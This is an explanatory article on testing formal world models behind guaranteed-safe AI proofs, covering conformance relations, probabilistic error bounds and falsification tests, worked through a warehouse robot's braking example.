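# Testing Formal World Models Against Observed Reality

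## What a proof about a model says about the world

A formal safety proof is a mathematical argument that a system cannot cause some stated harm, or can cause it only with a small, known probability. Engineers have written such proofs for aircraft controllers and for parts of operating systems, and some AI researchers now want the developers of powerful AI systems to supply them too. Every such proof is about a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. It protects people only if the real surroundings behave as the description allows, and checking that requires comparing the description with observations.

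### The three parts of a guaranteed-safe AI system

The best-known proposal for AI is called guaranteed-safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines it by three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions change its surroundings. A *safety specification* states formally which outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* checks the system's *policy*, the rule by which it chooses its actions, and produces a certificate that the policy meets the specification within the world model. The certificate, which outsiders can audit, may be a proof that harm never occurs or an upper bound on the probability of harm.

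A verifier needs a world model to determine whether a system will cause harm, because the world model describes what happens after the system produces an output. Without one, the verifier can check only how the system's outputs depend on its inputs, such as which command a controller sends for a given sensor reading.

In the formal version of the definition, the specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair (π, m) of a policy π and a world model m, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The same policy can score 1 under one model and 0 under another. The formula does not refer to the real world. A separate condition relates the model to the world: the model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, should allow too much rather than too little. No verifier can check that condition, because it concerns how the model relates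 to the world outside it.

Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs because they distrust testing alone. They note that a car that drives a million miles without an intervention probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same, and that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them. This objection is fair, but it also applies to the tests that support a world model, so engineers would still have to do testing, including tests of the world model itself.

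### A robot that must stop

A warehouse robot shows the arrangement in small. It drives at 2 m/s and brakes whenever a person is 2.5 m ahead; that is its policy. The safety specification requires it to come to rest before it reaches the person. The world model consists of a few assumptions:

- The robot travels at 2 m/s when the person comes within 2.5 m.
- The brakes take hold within 0.2 s.
- They then slow the robot at 1 m/s² or more.
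- The person stands still.

During the reaction time the robot covers at most 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 m. Braking from speed v at a constant deceleration a takes a distance of v²/(2a), which here is at most 4/2 = 2.0 m. The robot therefore stops within 2.4 m, which leaves a margin of at least 10 cm. A quicker reaction or harder braking only shortens the stopping distance, which completes the proof that no behaviour the model allows ends in a collision.

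Then someone mops the floor, and the robot brakes at only 0.8 m/s² on the wet surface. Its braking distance grows to 4/1.6 = 2.5 m, and it needs 2.9 m in all to stop. It hits the person while still moving at about 0.8 m/s. The proof contains no error, but its premise about the braking rate was false.

The 10 cm margin allows for brakes up to about 5% weaker than the model assumes, since the robot stops in time at any deceleration above roughly 0.95 m/s², but the wet floor made them 20% weaker.

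### Where the premises come from

Software engineers described this pattern well before anyone applied it to AI. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, wrote it as

E, S ⊢ R

where E describes the environment, S describes what the machine does at its interface with the environment, and R is the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from E and S by deduction, with no further knowledge of the environment. Jackson's example is a lift. The controller can only read sensors and switch a motor, yet the customer wants the car to stop level with the floor. Two facts about the environment bridge the distance: the floor sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises a further 8 inches after the motor goes off. A controller that cuts the motor when the sensor comes on will leave the car a quarter of an inch low. If a worn brake let the car run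 on for 10 inches, the same correct controller would leave a step for passengers to trip over.

Jackson adds that E has to describe the environment as it will be once the machine is in operation, because installing the machine may change it. Warehouse staff who learn that the robot always stops may begin to step out in front of it, and the assumption that people stand still would then be false.

Premises can also fail without any number being wrong. In *A reference model for requirements engineering*, a set of University of Waterloo course slides, Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) recount a real landing accident and credit the example to Jackson. An aircraft's control system permitted reverse thrust only when sensors detected pulses from turning wheels. Its developers had assumed that an aircraft is moving along the runway if and only if its wheels are turning. On a wet runway, the wheels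 skimmed over the water without turning, the system blocked the pilot from engaging reverse thrust, and the aircraft overshot the runway. The slides do not identify the flight, but in their account the software met its specification, and the fault lay in the assumption linking wheel rotation to movement along the runway.

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that a better proof could not have ruled this out. They call the difference between the environment model and the real world the "model gap". Proving that a model leaves out nothing important would require a formal description of the real world to compare it with, and that description would be another model. Adding wet floors to the robot's model still leaves out oil, ramps and heavy loads. Testing the system directly in the world does not close the gap either, because many conditions are too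 dangerous or too numerous to test and some do not exist yet.

Krentsel and colleagues allow an exception for tightly bounded problems. An adder for 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so a model that only has to cover the sums can include every case. Questions about timing or heat would need a larger model, which may have gaps of its own. The argument rules out certainty about open environments, but not a model that is good enough for a particular purpose, and Krentsel and colleagues discuss narrowing the gap with evidence from use.

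### Verification and validation

Engineers call the two kinds of checking verification and validation, though different fields use the terms differently. Easterbrook (2010), in *the difference between verification and validation*, gives the software engineer's version, drafted for a NASA facility in the 1990s. It defines validation as the question "Are we building the right system?" and verification as the question "Are we building the system right?" Validation in that sense includes checking whether the customer wanted this system at all.

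People who simulate physical systems use "verification" and "validation" more narrowly. *What is Verification and Validation?*, a leaflet from the engineering-simulation association NAFEMS, defines validation as determining how accurately a model represents the real world for the model's intended uses. The intended use matters because a braking model with an error of 20% may be good enough for scheduling deliveries but useless for deciding when to stop in front of somebody. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) uses "verification" to mean checking how accurately a computer program solves a model's equations. For the robot, that would mean checking that a simulator computes v²/(2a) correctly. It would not show that every behaviour the model allows is safe, which is what a formal proof shows.

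Here *verification* means proving something within a model, and *validation* means testing a model against observations of the real system. Validation in this sense does not address whether the specification requires the right thing, which is a separate problem. Godfrey and colleagues make the same distinction between proving things about a model and proving the model correct, and call the second an "empirical proof". That term is too strong, because observations can support or refute a model but cannot prove it.

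As proofs become easier to produce, false premises matter relatively more. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds a programme, due to run until the end of 2027, that builds tools with which AI agents can write formal models and proofs in bulk. Ammann observes in the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that when proving scales up, trust depends on the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, which people have to examine carefully.

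### Kinds of model and kinds of uncertainty

What counts as agreement with observations depends on the kind of model. Here, s is the present state of the world, a is the system's action, and s′ is the next state.

- A *deterministic* model gives exactly one next state: s′ = f(s, a). The robot brakes at exactly 1 m/s².
- A *nondeterministic* model gives a set of possible next states, with no probabilities attached: s′ ∈ F(s, a). The robot brakes at some rate of 1 m/s² or more.
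- A *probabilistic* model gives a probability for each next state: s′ ~ P(· | s, a). The robot brakes at 1 m/s² or more in, say, 99.9% of stops.

The robot's proof uses the nondeterministic kind, so it must hold for every braking rate in the set. A larger set is more likely to contain the real rate, but it also limits what can be proved. If the model allowed any rate down to zero, no stopping distance would be safe. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend nondeterminism for human behaviour, because an accurate predictive model of a person would be hard to build and harder to understand. Their formal definition combines sets with probabilities by having the model return a set of probability distributions for each state and action. Ammann's programme also aims to accommodate both Bayesian uncertainty, which people express as probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, where they can't assign probabilities.

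The kind of uncertainty also matters. *Parameter* uncertainty concerns the value of a constant, such as whether the brakes achieve 1.0 or 1.1 m/s² on this floor. More braking tests narrow the range. *Structural* uncertainty concerns the form of the model, such as whether there is one such constant or braking depends on water, load and brake temperature. A thousand more stops on a dry floor would not help answer that question. *Chance* is the variation from one stop to the next that remains even when the structure and constants are right. More tests measure its spread more precisely but do not reduce it.

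The wet floor can fall under any of these headings, depending on how the engineers wrote the model. If the model leaves out water, its structure is wrong. If it includes a friction constant for wet concrete, the engineers may have the wrong value. If it treats puddles as random events, a stop on a wet floor is a chance event the model already allows for, and the engineers need to check how often puddles occur.

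### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on a scale from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. Every level still requires testing, but what remains to be tested varies a good deal from one level to another.

| Level | World model | What remains to test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world lie implicit in training data and code. | The whole system, by trying it out. There is no separate description to compare with observations. |
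| 1 | A trained black-box simulator. | Its predictions, case by case. Nobody can read off where they cease to hold. |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models with probabilities. People check whether it gives enough credence to models that humans wrote. | Whether the human-written models are right, and whether the generated ones hold where no human has written any. |
| 3 | Causal models with probabilities that human experts have fully audited. | Whether the constants fit the actual site, and whether the experts all overlooked the same factor. |
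| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws, so that they allow everything the laws allow. | Whether the materials, wear and starting conditions match those in the model, and whether the system stays where the laws are known to be accurate. |
| 5 | None. The specification holds in every possible world. | Whether the specification captures the harm that matters, and whether the device matches its design. |

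Few useful properties qualify for Level 5, because they must hold in every possible world. "The controller never commands a speed above 2 m/s" can hold whatever the floor is like, but "the robot never hits anyone" can't hold in every world, because in some the floor is ice. A single system may mix levels, with stronger models for its hardware than for the people around it.

Dalrymple and colleagues place models that engineers write by hand at Level 4 or 5. That seems too high for the robot's model, because nobody derived its figure of 1 m/s² from the laws of physics. An engineer presumably measured some stops and chose a round number below the measured decelerations. Such a model could reach Level 3 at most, where experts have audited the model.

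Most of what AI researchers now call world models belongs at Level 1. The term has no settled meaning, as *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, acknowledges, but it usually refers to a trained network that predicts what will follow an action. Such networks can predict well and still be a poor basis for a guarantee. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone is not enough to infer safety. Suppose one in a hundred of the robot's stops happens on a wet floor, and a predictor always gives a stopping distance of 2.4 m. If that is exactly right on dry floors, the predictor's average error is only 5 mm, even though every wet stop injures someone.

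Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points to another difficulty: the assumptions, uncertainty bounds and operating limits on which a safety argument depends often lie outside the learned model, where nobody can check them against it. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is a research agenda proposing learned models that people can also analyse formally. It cites early work in which researchers measured the error of the simplified model, but such models are not yet an established tool.

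### What testing has to find out

An imperfect model can still support a weaker guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case: if a policy is provably safe within the model for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the policy is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Count each stop by the robot as a step and let ε be one in ten thousand. The guarantee is then about 90% over a thousand stops and 37% over ten thousand. Everything depends on ε, and the proof does not supply it. It has to come from evidence about the warehouse, which means answering some plain questions:

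- How closely must real stopping distances agree with the model before the proof holds for the real robot?
- What measurement would show that the model is wrong, once engineers have allowed for errors in their instruments?
- If they adjust the braking figure until the model fits the data, have they found the true figure or covered up a missing factor such as water?
- Where the model gives probabilities, do the events happen that often?
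- Did the tests include the floors, loads and temperatures that the robot will meet at work?
- Do data from a robot that drove cautiously still apply once a new policy drives it harder?
- If an AI system wrote the model, does the model describe this warehouse, or is it merely free of formal errors?
- Once the robot is in use, how soon would anyone notice that the floor had changed?
- How many safe stops are enough to stake a person's life on the next one?

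## When a model is accurate enough for its proofs to carry over

The robot's proof is about the world model, but the people in the warehouse need a conclusion about the robot. An argument with two premises connects them:

1. The model satisfies the safety specification.
2. The robot conforms to the model.
3. Therefore the robot satisfies the specification.

The verifier establishes the first line, and validation has to support the second. Althoff (2023), in *Checking and Establishing Reachset Conformance in CORA 2023*, defines *conformance* as a relation between system and model that makes this inference valid. That definition does not specify what an engineer should measure. Researchers have proposed several concrete relations, and they are not interchangeable. *Conformance Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems* compares two published theories of conformance and finds that they differ fundamentally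 and coincide only under certain assumptions. Anyone who reports that a model "conforms" needs to name the relation they used.

### Three relations between system and model

The relations below compare *outputs*, quantities that someone can observe in the real system and compute in the model, such as the robot's distance from the person. An *input* is whatever drives the system from outside, such as a braking command. A *trace* is the sequence of outputs over one whole run.

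- *Trace conformance*: for every input, each trace that the real system can produce is also a trace of the model.
- *Simulation relation*: each state of the real system has a matching state in the model. Whenever the system moves, the model can move to a state that matches the new one, with the same outputs. (The name has nothing to do with running a simulator.)
- *Reachset conformance*: for every input and at every time, each output that the real system can reach is one that the model can reach at that time.

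Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues (2016), in *Reachset Conformance Testing of Hybrid Automata*, gave the last relation its formal definition. Write Reachₜ(S, u) for the set of outputs that S can have at time t under input u. The real system R conforms to the model M if

Reachₜ(R, u) ⊆ Reachₜ(M, u) for all t and all u.

A simulation relation implies trace conformance, which implies reachset conformance. Neither converse holds. An example from Roehm and colleagues shows that reachset conformance does not imply trace conformance. The real output is 0.5 sin(t + c), where the starting phase c can take any value. The model's output is constant, at any value between −1 and 1. The real output always lies between −0.5 and 0.5, inside the model's range, so reachset conformance holds. But no real trace is constant, so none is a trace of the model. A proof that the model's output never exceeds 1 therefore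 carries over to the real system, but a proof that it never changes does not.

The same thing can happen with the robot. Suppose in some runs of a model the robot brakes and stays at rest, and in others it never brakes. If the real robot stops and then sets off again, its speed at each moment still matches the speed in some run of the model. But "once stopped, the robot stays stopped" is true of the model and false of the real robot. To transfer a property like this, which links one moment to another, engineers need trace conformance. For a property of the internal state, such as "the brake pads never exceed 300°C", they need a simulation relation, unless the pad temperature is one of the outputs.

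### Relations that need the internal state

The robot's full state includes the temperature of its brake pads and the film of water under each wheel, and nobody measures those. Althoff concludes that simulation relations are useful for comparing two models whose equations are known, but cannot be used for real systems, where only measurements are available. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) slightly qualifies this by checking a version of the relation on recordings from an industrial robot arm, with the measured joint angles and velocities taken as the whole state. This is possible because the model has no other state variables, but the resulting guarantee covers only the filtered measurements, not the rest of what happens inside the arm.

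When both states are visible, a simulation relation only needs to be checked over single steps, because the state contains everything in the past that matters for the future. If the model can match every step, it can match a run of any length.

The "sound abstraction" that Dalrymple and colleagues require at Level 4 of their scale is a relation of this kind. Dalrymple and colleagues define it with three maps. The map f takes a detailed state to a probability distribution over the next detailed states, g does the same for the simplified states of the model, and a links each detailed state to the simplified states that describe it. The abstraction is sound if

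f ; a ⪯ a ; g

where the map on the left of each semicolon acts first. In words, moving and then simplifying must give nothing that simplifying and then moving does not allow. For the robot, simplifying might mean forgetting everything except position and speed. Someone can prove this relation outright, because both sides are mathematics. The proof then ties the simple model to a detailed description of the physics, and the match between that description and this particular warehouse remains a matter for measurement.

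### Why safety needs reachset conformance and no more

A safety property here forbids certain outputs at certain times. Let Bₜ be the set of outputs forbidden at time t. Reachset conformance is sufficient for such a property to carry over from the model to the real system, because it means that the real system's reachable set at each time lies inside the model's. If the model's reachable set at time t does not intersect Bₜ, the real system's cannot either.

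It is also necessary that the model can reach every output the real system can reach at the same time. Suppose the real system can reach some output y at time t that the model cannot. Then the model satisfies a specification that forbids y at time t, but the real system violates it. Any weaker condition would therefore allow at least one false conclusion about safety.

Conformance is necessary for transferring every safety property at once, but a single specification may need less. If the robot's model also capped braking at 3 m/s², a robot that braked at 4 m/s² would fail to conform, but it would only stop sooner. An engineer who finds a mismatch should therefore check whether it could cause a violation of the specification before discarding the model.

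The model's outputs must include the quantities the specification is about. For example, an aircraft model could conform perfectly in its wheel speeds but support no conclusion about the aircraft's movement along a wet runway. Conformance must also hold for all inputs and at all times. Engineers can compare only a finite number of measurements with the model, so for a physical system they can check conformance on samples but cannot prove it.

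Software can rarely calculate a reachable set exactly, so it calculates a somewhat larger one. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) points out that the safety proof must therefore use the same method as the conformance check, or one that gives larger sets. Otherwise a measurement could fall inside the set used for the check but outside the smaller set used for the proof, and the proof would not cover something the system has already done.

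### Conformance is not predictive accuracy

A deterministic model has exactly one trace for each input. A real system conforms to the model only if it produces that trace every time, and no physical brake does. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff note that engineers usually fit such models to minimise the average prediction error, but a small average does not limit how far the system may stray from the model on a given run. The predictor in the wet-floor example fails in this way despite its average error of 5 mm.

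A model that predicts poorly, however, can be made to conform. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, ran a car brake on a test bench under eight sets of conditions, some involving heat, water or corrosion. They first fitted a deterministic model with six adjustable constants to each run separately, then fitted a single version to six of the runs together. The single version's mean squared error for brake pressure was 0.175, roughly 8 to 17 times the 0.010 to 0.023 of the separately fitted models.

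They kept this inaccurate model but let its constants vary within bounds just wide enough for the reachable sets to contain all six runs. The sets also contained the two runs they had held back. The central prediction was as poor as before, but a proof about this set-valued model would at least have covered everything the brake did on the bench.

The experiment shows how the method works, but it is weak evidence about brakes in general because it had only eight runs, all with the same disc, pads and commanded pressure. For a model with six bounds fitted to six runs, the guarantee from the article's formula for expected coverage of a new run, 1 − 6/(6 + 1), is at best one in seven. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues acknowledge that a useful guarantee would need considerably more tests, with more varied inputs.

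### What wide bounds cost

As Althoff observes, adding a large amount of nondeterminism easily makes a model conformant, but many true safety properties then become unprovable.

If engineers lower the model's minimum deceleration from its present 1 m/s², the robot has to drive more slowly for the proof to hold. The last column gives the highest speed at which the robot provably stops within 2.5 m, with the same reaction time of 0.2 s.

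| Weakest braking the model allows | Longest stop from 2 m/s | Highest provably safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s² | 2.4 m | 2.04 m/s |
| 0.8 m/s² | 2.9 m | 1.84 m/s |
| 0.5 m/s² | 4.4 m | 1.48 m/s |
| 0.1 m/s² | 20.4 m | 0.68 m/s |

Suppose the floor is in fact always dry and the brakes always achieve 1 m/s². The robot is then safe at 2 m/s, but its operators can't prove this with any of the lower three bounds. They would have to slow the robot down, make it brake earlier or do without the proof. Slowing it enough to cover the wet floor lowers its speed by about a tenth, which seems reasonable, but covering something close to ice lowers it by two thirds.

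The sensible aim is the smallest set that still contains the system's behaviour. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff treat this as an optimisation problem, holding the model's equations fixed and looking for the smallest bounds that satisfy a chosen relation on all the recorded runs. In one experiment, they simulated a small drone that was 5% heavier than its model and tested the resulting models on new runs. The reachset-conformant models reproduced none of the new traces. The trace-conformant models reproduced 97% of them, with sets about 1% larger. Models that satisfied the simulation relation needed sets about two thirds wider in each output dimension. The experiment covered one simulated drone, so it gives little reason to expect the same results elsewhere.

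Conformance is even harder to establish for large models. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues prove that connecting reachset-conformant models in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop that uses only earlier outputs produces a model that is also reachset conformant. Different teams can therefore model different parts and join the results. The joined model usually predicts a wider range of outputs than one fitted as a whole, because it allows the worst cases of two parts to coincide even where they never do. The predicted range of braking torque widened for this reason when the researchers joined separate models of the brake's hydraulics and friction.

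### Models that give probabilities

A probabilistic model can almost never match reality exactly, so the useful question is how much a small error costs. The usual measure is *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any single event:

TV(P, Q) = sup over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

If a stop is either wet or dry, and the model gives wet stops a probability of 1.0% when the true probability is 1.2%, the total variation distance is 0.002.

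Suppose the total variation between the real and the modelled next state is at most ε after every possible history. A technique called *coupling* then bounds the error over a whole run. It imagines the real system and the model running side by side and draws their random outcomes together, so that they coincide as often as possible while each keeps its own correct probabilities. *Dual-Frontier* (2026), on when an agent can trust its world model, spells out the construction:

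1. Start both in the same state, with the same action.
2. For each possible next state, take the smaller of its two probabilities. These overlaps add up to 1 − TV, which is at least 1 − ε.
3. With that probability, draw one next state from the overlap and give it to both. Otherwise, draw the two next states from what is left of each distribution.
4. As long as the two have agreed so far, they share a state and a history, so repeat from the second step.

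Each step preserves the agreement with probability at least 1 − ε, so the two agree for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. In a run where they agree throughout, either both cause harm or neither does. If the policy causes harm within n steps with probability p in the model, the real probability is therefore at most

p + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

and when p is zero, this is the guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues give. The argument does not assume that errors at different steps are independent, because ε limits the difference whatever has happened before. The same bound holds for a model that returns a set of distributions, provided the real distribution is always within ε of some member of the set and the proof covers every way of choosing members.

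Over 10,000 steps, the earlier ε of 10⁻⁴ gives only 0.37, while an ε of 10⁻⁶ gives 0.990. The result depends mainly on the product nε, since (1 − ε)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵋ when ε is small. The length of a step therefore matters a great deal. Ten thousand steps may be months of work if a step is one stop by the robot, but they take only 100 seconds if a step is one cycle of a controller that runs a hundred times a second.

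Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove that no better bound holds in general. Their example has one process that never enters a certain state and another that enters it with probability ε at every step. After k steps, the probabilities of having entered it differ by exactly 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. Many real errors do not build up like this. In the paper's weather example, a simplified model puts the chance of two consecutive rainy days in the next three at 0.3654. The exact answer is 0.3658, so the error is well inside the guaranteed margin. A guarantee of 0.37 means that the proof can no longer rule out with any confidence that the robot will hit someone, not that it probably will.

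Bian and Abate examine a weaker definition of "close at each step" from earlier papers, which compares probabilities only for whole groups of related states. For example, a floor might have 101 grades of wetness, from dry to flooded, with the chance of a crash rising by one percentage point from each grade to the next. Under the weaker definition, all the grades can form one group, because each resembles the next. A robot that always meets the dry floor and one that always meets the flooded floor then count as close, although the first never crashes and the second always does. Bian and Abate prove that such a difference can arise after only two steps, however small ε is.

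Total variation can also be too strict. If a model has the robot stop at exactly 2.400 m and the real robot always stops at 2.401 m, the total variation is 1, the largest possible value, even though the error is only one millimetre. For quantities like distance, it is often better to bound the deviation itself and add that much margin to the specification. If the real robot is always within 5 cm of some run of the model, a proof that every modelled run stops at least 6 cm short of the person guarantees that the real robot also stops short of them.

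### The burden of knowing ε

The bound arguably only shifts the difficulty to finding ε, and computing power alone cannot determine ε. *RECREG* (2026), on safe reinforcement learning, separates two errors in a probability of harm estimated by running a learned model many times. The first is sampling error, which about 18,400 simulated runs are enough to bring below one percentage point with 95% confidence. The second comes from the model itself. It grows, in the worst case, in proportion to the number of steps, and more simulated runs do not reduce it.

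An average over test data is not a safe substitute for ε either. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) notes that, without further assumptions about how a model's error is distributed, all of it may fall on a single state-action pair. The coupling argument does allow some averaging. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2026) bounds the error over a run by the sum of the one-step errors, which need not be equal. *Dual-Frontier* weights each of these errors by how often the policy reaches the state where it occurs. A large error about one puddle adds little to the total if the robot crosses the puddle once in a million steps, but it adds more under a new policy that takes the robot there more often.

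One can also compare whole runs instead of step-by-step errors. *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) develops statistical tests, with stated confidence levels, of whether two probabilistic systems conform in this sense. This avoids the pessimistic error bounds that come from adding up the worst case at each step, but each complete run counts as only one observation, and the runs have to be as long as the period the guarantee covers.

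Dalrymple and colleagues answer a broader version of the objection, that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. One reply is that a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. This is correct, but the stated uncertainty needs evidence just as ε does. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that good enough world models are possible. This seems less convincing, because such a system could correct its course along the way, and its success would not give anyone else a model they could inspect, let alone a known ε. Their last reply is that every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world, and using a world model at least makes them explicit. This is the best of the replies, because people can test an explicit assumption about single steps, although stating the assumption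 does not reduce ε.

For a set-valued model, ε is the chance at each step that reality falls outside the set, so engineers can reduce it by widening the set. Suppose one stop in a hundred happens on a wet floor, where the robot brakes at 0.8 m/s², and one in a million on something slicker. If the model assumes braking of at least 1 m/s², ε is about 0.01 per stop, and the guarantee is close to zero after a thousand stops. If it assumes at least 0.8 m/s², ε is 10⁻⁶ and the guarantee over ten thousand stops is 0.990, as long as the robot drives no faster than 1.84 m/s. That speed limit is worth accepting if the one-in-a-million figure is right.

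## Tests that can refute a model

The figure of one slick floor in a million stops would have to come from observation, which can refute a model but cannot confirm it. The robot conforms to its model only if the model can produce every output the robot could reach, and a recorded stop gives only the outputs it did reach. A single recorded output that the model cannot produce is enough to refute the model. No number of recorded stops can show that the robot conforms, because an unrecorded stop could still give an output that the model cannot produce.

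Althoff notes an exception for a few special systems, which don't include warehouse robots. If a system is linear and free of disturbances, and the instruments are perfect, a finite number of measurements can determine its model uniquely.

### Running a conformance check

Roehm, Rausch and Althoff (2022), in *Reachset Conformance and Automatic Model Adaptation for Hybrid Systems*, set out the usual check, which looks for a counter-example:

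1. Run the real system and record its inputs, its outputs, the time of each reading and the best estimate of its starting state.
2. Give the model the same inputs and starting state, and compute the set of outputs it can reach at each recorded time. Where software cannot compute this set exactly, use a somewhat larger one.
3. Enlarge the set in every direction by the largest possible measurement error.
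4. Look for readings outside the enlarged set. One is enough to refute the model.

Both enlargements make the check more lenient, so a reading that still falls outside is a genuine counter-example, provided the error bound is right.

The robot's model allows any braking rate of 1 m/s² or more. Suppose the instruments measure that rate to within 0.05 m/s².

| Reading (m/s²) | Possible true rate (m/s²) | Verdict on "at least 1 m/s²" |
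|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 0.88 to 0.98 | Refuted, because every possible value is below 1 |
| 0.97 | 0.92 to 1.02 | Undecided |
| 1.02 | 0.97 to 1.07 | Undecided |
| 1.08 | 1.03 to 1.13 | This stop agreed with the model |

Althoff calls a reading like 0.93 a *falsifying* measurement and one like 1.08 a *conformant* measurement. A reading from 0.95 up to 1.05 is neither, and engineers should not count it as a pass. Less precise instruments widen this range. With an error of ±0.2, a stop on the wet floor at 0.8 m/s² could give any reading from 0.6 to 1.0, and only a reading below 0.8 would refute the model.

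Repeating an inconclusive measurement helps if the errors vary independently around zero. Twenty readings of 0.97 would then count heavily against the model. But if a miscalibrated sensor reads 0.05 too low every time, all twenty readings are consistent with brakes that achieve 1.02.

A robot can still be safe when its model has been refuted. After a reading of 0.93, the true rate may be as high as 0.98, and the robot stops in time at any rate above roughly 0.95. The engineers know that their premise is false, but they still have to find out how far off it is.

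A crude calculation can also let a false model pass. In their 2016 article, Roehm and colleagues checked many versions of a simple car model against the same simulated drive, first by drawing a box around the reachable set and then by outlining it in 600 directions. Some versions that passed the box check failed the finer one. Long recordings cause a similar problem, because the computed set tends to become looser over time. CORA, Althoff's software for these checks, can therefore split a recording into short overlapping tests, each starting one sample after the previous one.

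### Choosing tests that the model might fail

A model that wrongly leaves out water would pass any number of tests on a dry floor. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test *severe* if the claim being tested would probably fail if it were false. One stop on a wet floor is a severe test of the claim that the brakes always achieve a deceleration of 1 m/s², at least against the possibility that water weakens them.

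Suppose again that one stop in a hundred happens on a wet floor. Fifty ordinary stops would have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of including a wet one, so the false model would more likely than not pass. Three hundred stops would raise the chance to 95%. An engineer who wets the floor deliberately needs only one stop, but has to think of testing that condition.

After choosing which conditions to test, engineers must choose inputs, and a car's steering and throttle can vary over time in endless ways. By default, CORA draws inputs at random. This wastes effort when many inputs lead to similar behaviour, so Roehm and colleagues select for coverage instead. They generated 5,000 random two-second manoeuvres, computed the region that their simple car model could reach in each, and built a test set by repeatedly adding the manoeuvre that most enlarged the combined region. Four manoeuvres met their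 target of 96% of the region that all 5,000 covered. In tests against a more detailed simulated car, those four did well at refuting versions of the simple model, though one random set of four did better.

This kind of coverage can miss errors in the model under test, because that model determines which inputs count as redundant. If the model leaves out water, a wet stop and a dry stop have the same reachable set, and the method would discard one of them as a duplicate.

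Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014), in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, search for inputs that make two systems behave differently. They count two traces as close if every point on each has a point on the other within τ in time and ε in value. Their software runs both systems on the same input, scores how far the pair is from breaking that tolerance, and chooses further inputs to lower the score. A negative score means the pair has broken the tolerance, which makes the input a counter-example. A search that accepts only lower scores can get stuck at an input where the score is still positive but every small change raises it. They therefore use methods such as simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts an input with a higher score to escape.

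They can also estimate how closely two systems agree by repeating the search with different tolerances. They compared two versions of an engine's fuel controller, one that uses look-up tables and one that replaces them with polynomials. With τ fixed at 0.01, they estimated that the smallest workable ε lies between 0.7175 and 0.7183. The upper figure is less certain than the lower one, because the search found an input that breaks the lower tolerance but merely failed to find one that breaks the upper tolerance before it stopped.

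Both controllers were simulations, where another run takes little effort. With a real robot, every step of the search is a real stop, and the search moves toward the stops most likely to go badly. CORA can restrict the inputs so that the model stays out of dangerous states, but this protects the robot only if the model is accurate, which is what the test is meant to check.

*Temporal and Spatial Fault Detection for Connected Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Araujo, Mousavi and Nejati, measures how much searching helps in systems with random behaviour. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) points out that most conformance methods do not cover such systems. A single reading rarely refutes a probabilistic model, because the model usually gives almost every output some probability. Testers therefore have to repeat each run and compare distributions.

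Araujo and colleagues simulated a platoon of five vehicles linked by radio and made 100 small changes to its software, 90 of which counted as real faults. For each input, they ran the original and the altered version 50 times and estimated the distribution of the output at each moment. They compared the two distributions using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. An altered version failed if the distance exceeded 0.5 at any moment, after allowing for a time shift of up to one second.

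Random inputs exposed 71 of the 90 faults, simulated annealing exposed 81, and a genetic algorithm, which builds new inputs from the most promising earlier ones, exposed 85. Even the best set of tests therefore missed five known faults. None of the ten harmless changes caused a failure. An earlier method, which adds up the distance over the whole run, found 70, 77 and 79 faults with the same inputs. The gap was widest when the researchers added brief spikes to the output. The earlier method then caught 65 of 90, because a short spike adds little to a total, while the new one caught 82. The researchers chose the faults and tolerances and used only one simulated system, so the percentages may not hold in other cases.

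### When the test itself is at fault

A model never predicts a reading alone. The prediction also depends on assumptions about the test:

M, A ⊢ O

where M is the model, A the assumptions about sensors and set-up, and O the expected observation. If O turns out false, then M or A is false, but logic does not determine which. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about experiments in physics early in the twentieth century, and philosophers call it the Duhem problem.

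The reading of 0.93 m/s² could be due to weak brakes, a sensor error of more than 0.05 m/s², or a sloping floor. A downward slope of 7 mm per metre reduces the braking rate by about 0.07 m/s² (0.007 × 9.81), so a robot that achieves exactly 1 m/s² on the level would achieve 0.93 m/s² there. If only the test bay slopes, the set-up was wrong, but if the warehouse aisles slope too, the model is wrong, because the robot will have to stop on them.

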